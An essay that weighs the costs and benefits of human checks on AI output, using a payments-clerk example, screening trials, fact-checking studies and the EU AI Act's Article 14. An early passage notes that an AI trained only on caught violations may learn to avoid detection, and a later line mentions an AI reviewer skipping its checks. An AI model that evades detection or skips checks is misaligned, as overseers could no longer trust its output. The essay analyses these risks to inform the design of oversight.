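Most errors people encounter in AI output today are probably accidents. A system that misreads an account number because the invoice is blurred will do so whether or not anyone checks, even if the checks are announced. For such errors the basic argument still holds. *Inspector Leadership*, a book chapter on verification, notes that even inspected parties with a possible motive to cheat comply in the vast majority of cases.

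Arms-control officials have similarly complained that game theorists always assume a state will break the treaty it has just ratified. Avenhaus replied that the analysis has to consider violations to show that compliance is the better choice. A firm can likewise pay for deterrence without believing that anyone is cheating. Suppose an exploiter would corrupt one payment in 1,000 when nobody checks, costing the firm an average of $10 per payment over all payments. Committing to checks that cost 63 cents per payment is worthwhile if the firm puts the chance that such an exploiter exists above about 6%, even ignoring the accidental errors the checks catch.

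That calculation assumes that checks deter the exploiter. They may not deter an AI system, because it isn't obvious that the system loses anything by being caught. Its developer can retrain or withdraw it, but this works as a penalty only if the system acts to avoid it. With no penalty, violations remain profitable even if the clerk checks every payment, since she misses one violation in five. In the example, the penalty b must be at least a quarter of the gain g for checking every payment to deter violations.

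Even if checks don't deter the system, they can reduce future violations, because a developer who learns of a violation can change the system. But if training penalizes only the violations that checkers catch, the system may learn to avoid detection instead of learning to comply. The recorded error rate would fall in either case, so the clerk couldn't tell from her own checks which had happened.

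## Targeted and cheaper checks

So far the clerk has mostly used one error rate for every payment, though she can often tell which payments are more likely to be wrong. Checking only those can still be worthwhile long after it has stopped being worth checking every payment. Checking also stays worthwhile for longer if each check costs less or finds more errors.

### Checking where errors are likely

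Suppose the AI gets 0.1% of payments wrong on average, and 2% of payments are flagged as doubtful. The flag could come from a low confidence score or a simple rule about new suppliers. Flagged payments are wrong 4% of the time and the rest about 0.02% of the time. As before, a check costs $5 and finds 80% of errors, and an error costs $10,000.

Checking a flagged payment gains 4% × 0.8 × $10,000 − $5, or $315, on average, while checking any other payment loses $3.40. The table shows the average gain across all payments, including those the clerk skips, and how it changes if every error rate falls tenfold and then tenfold again.

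| Average error rate | Error rate of flagged payments | Gain from checking everything | Gain from checking only flagged payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 4% | $3.00 | $6.30 |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | −$4.20 | $0.54 |
| 0.001% | 0.04% | −$4.92 | −$0.04 |

In the first row, about ten payments in every 10,000 are wrong, and eight of those ten are flagged. If the clerk checks everything, she finds eight errors for $50,000. If she checks only the 200 flagged payments, she finds about six for $1,000. The firm is better off with the second option, since it saves $49,000 and misses only about two more errors.

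Flags only delay the point at which the clerk should stop checking. She should stop checking even flagged payments once their error rate falls below her usual break-even rate of 1 in 1,600. With these flags, that happens when the error rate across all payments falls to about 1 in 64,000.

The flags also have to keep predicting errors. Suppose an update makes the AI misread a common type of invoice with full confidence, and the error rate of unflagged payments rises from 0.02% to 0.5%. Checking each unflagged payment would now bring a gain of $35, but the clerk isn't checking them. Her checks of flagged payments find as many errors as before, so she would notice the change only if she also checked some unflagged payments at random, as under a committed audit. Her 6,000 clean checks would show that she can safely skip unflagged payments only if every check was of an unflagged payment.

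### AI systems that signal doubt

An AI's confidence scores are useful as flags if they are lower when it is wrong. Li and Steyvers (2025), in *Beyond Accuracy*, call this property metacognitive sensitivity. One way to measure it is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. At 50% the scores are useless as flags, and at 100% they separate right from wrong perfectly. The flags in the clerk's example are very good by this measure, with a sensitivity of about 98% if confidence follows one bell curve for right payments and another for wrong ones.

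Sensitivity is different from calibration, which means that the scores match the AI's accuracy on average. An AI that reports 99.9% confidence in every payment and is right 99.9% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the clerk can't use its scores to choose which payments to check.

Li and Steyvers tested how much sensitivity helps people. They showed 110 participants three-second animations of coloured dots and asked which of four colours was the most common. Participants gave an answer, saw an AI's answer with its confidence score, and could then change their minds. Without the AI, they were right about 55% of the time. The table compares their final accuracy with that of an ideal decision-maker who is always 55% likely to be right alone and takes the AI's answer whenever its confidence implies a higher chance of being right. The ideal figures come from putting the experiment's values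 into Li and Steyvers's formula.

| AI's accuracy | Sensitivity of its confidence | Ideal final accuracy | Participants' final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 50% | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 76% | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 89% | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 99% | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 99% | 77% | 78% |

Participants did better with the AI that was right 55% of the time than with three of the four that were right 66% of the time, because they could see when to ignore it. But Li and Steyvers also noted that a person who could only guess should follow the AI whatever its confidence, so the more accurate AI is always better for her.

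These AIs were wrong at least a third of the time, and participants saw the right answer after each of 100 trials, so they had many chances to learn what the scores meant. Someone working with an AI that errs once in 1,000 outputs would have very few chances to learn this.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish breast-screening trial MASAI tested targeting on a large scale. In standard screening, two radiologists read each mammogram, so the second acts as a check on the first. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results for about 106,000 women, half of whom had standard screening. For the other half, an AI scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for risk. Those scoring 10 went to two radiologists and the rest to one. The AI also helped the radiologists spot suspicious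 areas.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in diagnosis, reports that AI-supported screening in the trial reduced the reading workload by 44.2%. Giving every mammogram one reader instead of two would have reduced it by 50%, so roughly one in nine must have had a second reader. The radiologists still found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women instead of 5.0.

Gommers and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether radiologists would miss more cancers when most mammograms had only one reader. They counted interval cancers, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years of the last one. The rate was 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 with standard screening, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). This met the trial's standard for showing that AI support was not meaningfully worse, which allowed an increase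 of up to 20%, but it doesn't show that AI support reduced interval cancers. Screening with AI support detected 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% for standard screening, and both gave equally few false alarms.

This is strong evidence that a firm can remove many second checks without harm if it chooses them well. The cause of the improvement is less clear, because the radiologists in the AI group also saw the AI's marks on the images, which may have helped more than the allocation of second readers did. Per 1,000 women, they found 1.4 more cancers at screening, but the group had only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might never have caused harm, and Sánchez notes that the trial did not measure overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

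The trial also kept one radiologist on every mammogram, with good reason. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* examined the same AI in a separate group of women whose outcomes were already known. The version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers found at screening but only 45.0% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% and left the second almost unchanged, at 44.5%. Some interval cancers may have been too small to see at screening, but the newer version improved only on cancers that radiologists were already finding.

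### Making a check cheaper

The break-even error rate, c/(d·L), falls if checks become cheaper or find a larger share of errors, but there is more room to reduce the cost. If the clerk found every error instead of four in five, her break-even rate would fall only from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 2,000. If the payment screen showed the account number next to the relevant line of the invoice, and this cut the cost of her comparison from $5 to 50 cents, the rate would fall from 1 in 1,600 to 1 in 16,000.

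Automatic tests can be cheaper still. A test that costs $500 to write and runs on 10,000 outputs costs 5 cents per output. That figure falls as volume grows, whereas the clerk spends $5 on every payment. But a test finds only the kinds of error its author thought of. A program can also confirm that each step of a formal proof follows from earlier ones, so nobody has to reread the steps, but somebody still has to check that the theorem is the one they wanted.

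Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argued in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an AI's explanation helps a person decide well only if it lets them verify the answer. An explanation can be easy to understand, or describe the AI's reasoning faithfully, without doing this. For example, the clerk gains little from learning that the supplier's name had a large influence on the AI's output, but a link to the account number on the invoice lets her check the answer in seconds. This fits the maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made checking easier. Fok and Weld were pessimistic about how often explanations can help, because many decisions are hard to verify whatever the AI shows. A highlighted passage in a job application, for instance, cannot prove that the applicant will do well.

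*The Checking Problem* (Ahuja, 2026), a July preprint by an independent researcher, measured how much of an AI's output a person still has to check. Ahuja tested four AI models on six kinds of document work from regulated financial firms, such as extracting a fund's terms and reconciling accounts. The study assumed that a reviewer checks the items with the lowest confidence scores first and wants at most 1% of all items to contain an uncaught error. Ahuja used half of the cases to set the cut-off for checking and the other half to test it.

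If the AI gave no confidence scores, the reviewer had to check everything. When it had to cite its sources and state its confidence, she could check only 49% of items, and the errors she missed stayed within the limit in 17 of 20 combinations of task and model. When the AI also reread and corrected its own work, she checked 44%, but each item took about twice as long to produce and the missed errors stayed within the limit in only 16 combinations. Even with hindsight, a reviewer would have had to check an average of 47% of items in this set-up, so 44% was probably too little.

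The 100% figure follows largely from Ahuja's assumption that a reviewer has only confidence scores to go by. In practice, the reviewer could also learn which tasks are safer. Every model extracted fund terms without a mistake, while accuracy on reconciling accounts was about 80%.

The confidence scores were poor. On Li and Steyvers's measure, their sensitivity averaged about 63%, or 65% after the AI had reread its work. When the AI summarized real company filings, their sensitivity was only 52%, barely better than chance. In the clerk's example, flags with a sensitivity of 65% would be of little use. Only about 0.33% of the flagged payments, which make up 2% of the total, would be wrong, and they would include fewer than 7% of all errors. Checking only the flagged payments would gain 43 cents per payment, compared with $3 for checking everything. After a tenfold fall in the error rate, neither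 approach would pay for itself.

Citations were more useful because a program can check with almost no effort whether a cited passage appears in the document. On average, about 7% of cited passages did not. A person still has to judge whether a genuine passage supports the answer. Ahuja concluded that an AI can be worth using even under full review if checking its output takes much less work than producing it, as when copying terms from a contract, but not if checking takes almost as much work as making the decision. The study is small, most of its documents were synthetic, and about 5% of items were wrong, so it provides little evidence about systems that make one error in 10,000 items.

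### AI reviewers and shared errors

Firms can also have a second AI do the checking. Suppose an AI reviewer costs 5 cents a payment and flags 60% of wrong payments and 1% of right ones, and the clerk checks whatever it flags. At an error rate of 0.01%, a batch of 10,000 payments contains one wrong payment on average. The reviewer costs $500 for the batch and flags about 100 good payments, and checking those costs another $500. Since the clerk catches 80% of the wrong payments she checks, she and the reviewer together have a 48% chance of catching the wrong payment, which saves $4,800 on average. The firm gains $3,800, whereas it would lose $42,000 if the clerk checked every payment.

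This depends heavily on whether the reviewer can detect the first AI's mistakes. If both misread the same unusual invoices, the reviewer might flag only 10% of wrong payments. The average saving then drops to $800, and the scheme loses $200. Shared mistakes are a serious risk with two copies of one model, and using models from different providers doesn't remove that risk. Testing the reviewer on seeded errors may not reveal the problem, because those errors can be easier to notice than mistakes the reviewer would have made itself.

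Ahuja's results suggest that an AI may not benefit much from rereading its own work. Compared with the plain set-up, rereading improved accuracy in four combinations of task and model and lowered it in eleven, though chance could explain the difference.

A mistake in Ahuja's data shows how several checks can fail together. One answer key wrongly stated that a client was large enough to meet certain legal thresholds. Two models lost marks for giving the correct answer, and a third appeared perfect because it had made the same mistake as the key. The study's automatic data checks all passed because they relied on the key being correct. Ahuja found the problem only after noticing that a result looked implausible.

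In breast screening, an AI can replace one of two human readers. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes the ScreenTrustCAD trial, in which a radiologist and an AI found about 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with a confidence interval from no difference to 9% more. But two AI systems may be more likely to miss the same things than a person and an AI are.

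Trusting the reviewer raises the original question again. Suppose the first AI errs in 0.1% of payments, and the firm believes the reviewer catches 90% of those errors. If the firm corrects every error caught, it expects only 0.01% of payments to be wrong after the review, so the clerk has no reason to look at the ones the reviewer approved. But if the reviewer catches only 20%, the error rate after the review is 0.08% and the clerk should still be checking. To find out how many errors the reviewer misses, somebody has to check a large sample of the approved payments.

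Adding a third AI to check the second helps only with errors that the others don't share. If all the AI checkers miss the same 10% of the first AI's errors, adding more of them cannot bring the error rate below 0.01%. An AI reviewer may also skip its checks, as one did in Lijo's experiment when told errors were rare.

### When a person no longer adds accuracy

Targeted and cheaper checks are useful only if the person improves the outputs she looks at. If she checks every output, she corrects a share p·d of them and spoils a share (1 − p)·f, where f is again the probability that she changes a correct output. She therefore makes the outputs more accurate only if

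p > f/(d + f).

With d = 0.8 and f = 1%, this limit is about 1.2%. Below it, she introduces more errors than she removes, even if her time is free. The clerk's checking remains useful at lower error rates because her false corrections do much less harm than the errors she catches.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found such a limit in a fact-checking experiment. They recruited people online and paid them for accurately judging whether statements based on Wikipedia were true. Participants could search the web and also saw an estimate, from OpenAI's GPT-4o model without web access, of the probability that each statement was true. The researchers had adjusted these estimates so that, for example, 70% of statements with an estimate of 70% were true.

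People did better than the AI only when its estimate was uncertain, between 33% and 69%. At 50%, where the AI could do no better than a coin toss, they were right 62% of the time. Outside that range, they would have been right more often if they had accepted its answer. Agarwal and colleagues then recruited new participants to test several ways of dividing the work.

| Who decides | Correct answers |
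|---|---|
| People, without the AI's estimates | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's estimates | 72.3% |
| The AI | 73.3% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people without its estimates | 74.7% |
| The AI when confident, otherwise people with its estimates | 74.9% |

Dividing the work between people and the AI beat leaving everything to the AI by 1.6 percentage points. People who judged every statement with the AI's help took about 45 seconds per statement. Having them judge only the doubtful ones cut the average across all statements to about 20 seconds. Showing them the AI's estimates for the doubtful statements made no clear difference.

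A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI in this experiment, because she could always copy its answer. Participants didn't copy it often enough, mainly because they overrated their own judgement. When they were certain a statement was false, it was true 29% of the time. The recruiters in Dell'Acqua's experiment also overruled good advice. Sánchez describes a similar trial in which doctors diagnosing written cases scored 76% with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

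The exact range from 33% to 69% applies only to these participants, who were not professional fact-checkers, and to an AI that was wrong about a quarter of the time. A more accurate AI would have low confidence in fewer statements, so people would have fewer to judge.

*A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) models how the best arrangement changes as AI improves. In the model, a person and an AI have partly overlapping evidence about an unknown quantity. The person treats the AI's advice as independent of her own evidence, so she counts the shared evidence twice. For example, a doctor who has seen a worrying test result may take the AI's agreement as confirmation, although the AI relied on the same test.

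Statisticians measure how closely evidence pins down a quantity by its precision, which is one divided by the variance. Let τ₀ be the precision of what everyone knew beforehand, τ_H that of the person's evidence and τ_A that of the AI's, with T as the sum of all three. If λ is the share of the AI's evidence that the person already has, her average squared error with the AI's help is

1/T + 2λ·τ_A/T².

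The first term is the error she would make if none of the evidence overlapped, and the second is the error added by the overlap and by counting it twice. The error is 1/(τ₀ + τ_A) for the AI alone and 1/(τ₀ + τ_H) for the person alone. The table shows which error is smallest when τ₀ and τ_H are equal. Its numbers are the precision of the AI's evidence as a multiple of the person's.

| Share of the AI's evidence that the person has | Person alone is best | Person with AI is best | AI alone is best |
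|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Never | Below 2.6 | Above 2.6 |
| 60% | Below 0.4 | 0.4 to 1.2 | Above 1.2 |
| 80% | Below 1 | Never | Above 1 |

When the overlap is small, the person adds something until the AI's evidence is considerably better than hers. When the overlap is large, the best choice switches directly from the person alone to the AI alone. Amin and colleagues conclude that the AI alone eventually wins if AI keeps improving and people don't learn to use it better. They didn't test the model on data. The model also leaves out the cost of the person's time, so a firm would have reason to stop involving her earlier than the table indicates.

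The AI outperforms the person in this model because she combines the evidence badly. If she allowed correctly for the overlap, she would improve on the AI as long as she knew anything it didn't. A clerk who only rereads the invoice may have nothing to add once the AI reads invoices better than she does, but if she phones the supplier to confirm the account number, she has evidence the AI lacked.

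## Duties of oversight that do not depend on the return

At an error rate of 0.01%, checking 10,000 payments costs the firm $42,000 more than it saves. Many people would still want somebody to oversee the system. The $42,000 is the net cost of one form of oversight, and it doesn't prove them wrong, because they may want oversight for reasons other than the errors it catches.

At least four reasons for human oversight do not depend on the return from checking. Somebody should answer for each decision, the people it affects should be able to contest it, people should keep the skill to step in, and society should keep the power to correct or stop the system. Human oversight is any arrangement that lets people examine, correct or stop what an AI system does. Checking every output is only one such arrangement, and often the most expensive.

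### Someone to answer for the decision

If a wrong payment ruins a small supplier, the supplier will want a person to explain it and put it right. The firm's finance director can do this without having seen the payment. She chose the AI system and decided how many payments to check, and she can be asked to defend both choices. A clerk's approval of each payment adds to accountability only if the clerk could have prevented the error.

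Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for harm only if she understood the situation well enough and her actions contributed to the outcome. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) tested how responsible people feel when they have little influence. They showed 274 participants ten short videos of a delivery drone running into trouble, such as bad weather. Participants had seven seconds to pick an action or reject them all. One group could choose from all six actions. For the other groups, a simulated AI disabled some as unsafe, leaving four, two or one. In the last video, every action led to a crash.

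People with only one available action felt less responsible for the crash than those with two, four or six. Having more than two made no clear difference. Those with one action could still have rejected it, but participants rarely did so in any group, probably because doing nothing could not save the drone. Faas and colleagues call this a pseudo-choice. A clerk who can approve or delay a payment but has no time to examine it is in a similar position. The study measured how responsible people without relevant expertise felt in a simulation, not how much blame they deserved, but it suggests that an approval button may not be enough to make people feel responsible.

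Some duties apply to every output. An attorney who certifies a brief vouches for that brief, so an audit of her other briefs can't replace her certification. For most decisions, though, it is enough that an identifiable person answers for how the system is used and has the authority to change it.

### A way to contest the decision

People can contest a decision even if nobody checked it beforehand. Suppose a benefits office's AI system refuses 3,000 claims, ten of them wrongly. An official who reviewed every refusal would find at most one error in 300 cases. If 60% of the wrongly refused claimants appeal, and 5% of the others do, the office receives about 156 appeals, six of them justified, or one error in 26 cases. Like the flags on doubtful payments, appeals can make review worthwhile at error rates where checking everything is not. Claimants may also know relevant facts that the AI didn't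 have.

However, four of the ten wrongly refused claimants never appeal, and nobody appeals when the office wrongly grants a claim. To appeal, people also have to know that a decision was made and roughly why. If the harm is irreversible, an appeal comes too late. Oversight therefore needs random audits as well as appeals, and some decisions need a check before they take effect.

Whoever hears the appeal must be able to change the result. The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, restricts decisions that significantly affect a person and rest solely on automated processing. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article of July 2026, points out that regulators don't let organizations avoid this restriction with a token review. The reviewer needs the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh all the relevant data. An organization that relies on human involvement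 to avoid the restriction needs a person involved in every such decision, so auditing a sample would not be enough.

### The skill to intervene

The World Economic Forum article is mainly about skill and applies Bainbridge's old point about process operators to office work. It asks at what point a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them would lose the ability to notice a strategic omission. It concludes that better AI can weaken oversight.

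Preserving skill is a poor reason to check every output. The lawyer in the example checks every contract and still loses her drafting skill, because reviewing a contract is not the same as drafting one. The article instead recommends regular practice without the AI, just as pilots must regularly fly without the autopilot.

If the clerk practises by preparing one payment in 50 by hand, at $30 each, this adds an average of 60 cents per payment, compared with $5 per payment for checking them all. But if she makes mistakes in 1% of the payments she prepares, and nobody catches them, they cost another $2 on average across all payments. She should therefore practise on old invoices or have the AI check her work. The problem is more serious in medicine, where a doctor who works without a helpful AI to keep up her skills may give patients worse care.

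The article doesn't establish how quickly people lose skill. It cites error rates of around 55% in flight-simulator studies where pilots could have checked the automation and didn't, but this shows over-reliance, not lost ability. Its figures on AI progress show only that the systems have improved. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) cites more direct research, including a 2025 study by Budzyń and colleagues of endoscopists at several centres who had used AI in colonoscopy. That study was observational, so differences in patients or workload could also have affected its results. Even if endoscopists did become worse at finding growths on a screen, that would not show how fast lawyers or accountants lose their skills.

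How much skill is worth preserving depends on when people would need it. Gaube and colleagues mention power cuts and "model drift", in which a system's performance worsens over time. A firm that could wait for its payment system to come back needs less skill in reserve than a hospital.

### The power to correct or stop the system

A person can stop a system only if she notices that something is wrong, has the authority to act, and can do without the system afterwards. Checking a random sample of outputs can be enough to notice a problem. If auditors check a random share s of payments and find a share d of the errors in them, they have a probability s·d of finding any given error. On average, 1/(s·d) errors will have occurred by the time they find one. With d = 0.8, that is 125 errors if they check 1% of payments and about 12 if they check 10%.

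These numbers don't depend on the error rate. When errors come quickly, the auditors find one sooner, and stopping the system prevents more of the errors that would have followed. But if an update makes every payment wrong, a 1% audit will still let about 124 bad payments through, perhaps within minutes, before it finds one. The firm could limit the damage by capping the total it pays out each hour. Gaube and colleagues accept that real-time oversight may be infeasible for systems of many interacting agents, and point to restrictions that developers build in before deployment.

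If every firm dismisses the people who could prepare payments by hand, nobody can switch off a widely used AI payment system without halting payments across the economy. Each firm's decision may be sensible for the firm, because it doesn't bear the full loss of society's ability to change course. Having clerks approve individual payments would do little to restore that ability. Governments would need to require backup arrangements and make sure that officials can still judge the systems. The World Economic Forum article casts doubt on officials' ability to do so, noting that the EU's AI Office has to draw much of its expertise from the organizations it regulates.

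### What Article 14 requires

The best-known legal duty of this kind is in Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which applies to "high-risk" systems. These include safety components of certain regulated products and systems used in areas such as education, asylum and criminal proceedings. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a European Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

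According to the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The measures must be in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The people in charge of oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for anomalies;
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely automatically or too much on its output;
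- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
- interrupt the system with a stop button or something similar.

These provisions give people the means to intervene. They do not require a person to check every output, and in many cases would be compatible with random audits. Article 26 requires organizations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary skills.

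Laux and Ruschemeier believe this is the first EU legal provision to name a cognitive bias. They point out that the system's provider has the duty to enable awareness of the bias, although the bias also depends on the user's motivation and workplace. Awareness can correct over-trust, but it doesn't give a clerk a reason to check if she already knows the true error rate and has found that checking isn't worthwhile. The Act's definition doesn't clearly distinguish her from someone who over-trusts the system, since she also relies on its output automatically.

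Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd. An organization may not act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law.

Having two people check each face-recognition match may well be worth the effort, even though it looks like a duty that applies regardless of the return. Suppose a system compares 100,000 faces with a watchlist, ten of the people are on it, and the system recognizes nine of them. If it also wrongly matches 0.1% of the others, it produces about 100 false matches. It is right about 99.9% of the faces, yet more than nine in ten of its matches are wrong. If each verifier would accept 20% of the false matches, about 20 remain after one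 check and four after two independent checks. The second check helps much less if the same lookalikes fool both verifiers, and it also helps less if each verifier leaves the careful work to the other. Gaube and colleagues noticed a similar risk when they mapped out the oversight of a hiring system with two designated overseers.

None of these requirements applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them in July.

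| High-risk systems | Date on which Article 14 begins to apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, including remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
| Products and safety components covered by Annex I | 2 August 2028 |

The regulation cites delays in technical standards and in setting up national authorities as the reasons. It doesn't change Article 14. Systems already on the market before these dates are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. However, providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. The Omnibus also weakened a separate duty to ensure that staff understand AI. Organizations must now support their staff's "AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee any particular level.

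### Why a required review can become a formality

Suppose a law required the clerk to approve each payment, and 0.01% of payments contained errors. She can compare a payment with its invoice, which costs $5 of her time, or just click "approve", which costs almost nothing. Both leave the same record. The law obliges her to click, but it doesn't make a check any more likely to find an error. A personal penalty for each bad payment, like the threat of dismissal, would have to cost her more than $62,500 to make careful checking worth her while. The testers in Anthropic's coding experiment had to approve commands one at a time and still let through 86% of the dangerous ones.

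The firm may be content with this arrangement, because the clerk's name is on the record when something goes wrong. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) called a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". As the front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, the overseer absorbs the blame for a failure she could hardly have prevented, which protects the organization and the system's designers. This can also make failures more likely, because a firm that can shift half of a $10,000 loss onto the clerk has only half as much reason to pay for a better system or an audit.

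Ben Green's *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (2022) argues against such policies. Gaube and colleagues cite his warning that an overseer's mere presence can create an illusion of control. A city council might approve a doubtful system because an official will review its decisions, although nobody has shown that the official can find its mistakes. In that case the oversight requirement has made things worse, because the council might otherwise have rejected the system.

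In *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, Zanardelli (2025, revised January 2026) questions the related belief that human oversight is a safe compromise between manual work and full automation. The paper uses simulations to compare the economic value of people alone, machines alone and both together on tasks of varying complexity. On complex tasks, the combination could do best, but only if the person and the machine improved on each other's work. Otherwise it could do worse than either alone, because the organization paid for both without gaining enough in performance. Making the machine more cost-effective did not remove this problem. These results depend on the simulation's assumptions and concern economic value, not who takes the blame.

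Researchers who want to make oversight effective reply that it becomes an empty formality because it is poorly designed, not because involving people makes this inevitable. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer or less severe, so a reviewer who clicks without looking doesn't count as oversight. She needs relevant information that she can notice and interpret. She also needs the authority, skill and willingness to act, and an intervention that is feasible in the time available. An employer undermines these conditions by setting productivity targets that reward rapid acceptance of AI output.

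Gaube and colleagues also divide oversight into layers. One person may correct single outputs in real time, while others look for patterns across many outputs and retrain or redesign the system, and others enforce regulations and contracts. This partly answers the objection, because an auditor who finds one recurring fault can prevent thousands of errors, so her attention may remain worthwhile long after the clerk's has stopped being so. The framework helps the clerk less. It lists willingness as a requirement but can't make her willing, and errors remain rare however well her screen is designed. Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. They report that it exposed unclear responsibilities, but they did not measure whether it reduced harm.

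A regulator would also have to tell effective oversight from a formality. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) observes that traditional compliance tests can't easily do this. Laux and Ruschemeier explain part of the difficulty. Proving that an overseer relied too much on an AI requires knowing what she should have decided, and for many decisions nobody knows that. Where the right answer is clear, as with an account number, the regulator could plant errors and count how many the overseer catches, instead of counting her signatures. This would help much less with asylum claims or job applications, where people may disagree about the right decision.

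### When human intervention makes decisions worse

Some people object to these duties because an overseer who does her best can still make more mistakes than she corrects. Requiring her to intervene then leads to deaths or financial losses. Suppose an AI system makes 100,000 diagnoses and gets 1% of them wrong. A doctor reviews them all, corrects half of the errors and wrongly overrules 2% of the correct diagnoses. The number of wrong diagnoses rises from 1,000 to 2,480. If one wrong diagnosis in 100 is fatal, the review causes about 15 additional deaths.

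The doctor's error rates are invented, but people do sometimes make decisions less accurate by overruling an AI. In the drone experiment, participants chose more accurately only when the AI left them a single action. The AI's restrictions were always right in the rounds used to measure accuracy, which made this result more likely. Faas and colleagues nevertheless ask whether the law should require human oversight when a safer design removes the overseer's responsibility and her involvement brings no benefit.

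This objection is strong against a rule that gives a person the final say on every output, but much weaker against the other forms of oversight. A hospital could let the AI's diagnoses stand, audit a random sample, give any patient a second opinion on request, and withdraw the system if its error rate rose. Someone would still be accountable for its use. The few patients who asked for a second opinion might get a worse answer, but the rest would still benefit from the AI's accuracy.

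The objection also assumes that somebody can measure accuracy. This is realistic for diagnoses that a later test confirms, but asylum and hiring decisions may have no agreed answer to compare the person and the AI with. Part of an overseer's job in such cases is to judge whether a decision is fair, so a lower rate of agreement with past decisions wouldn't show that she had made things worse.
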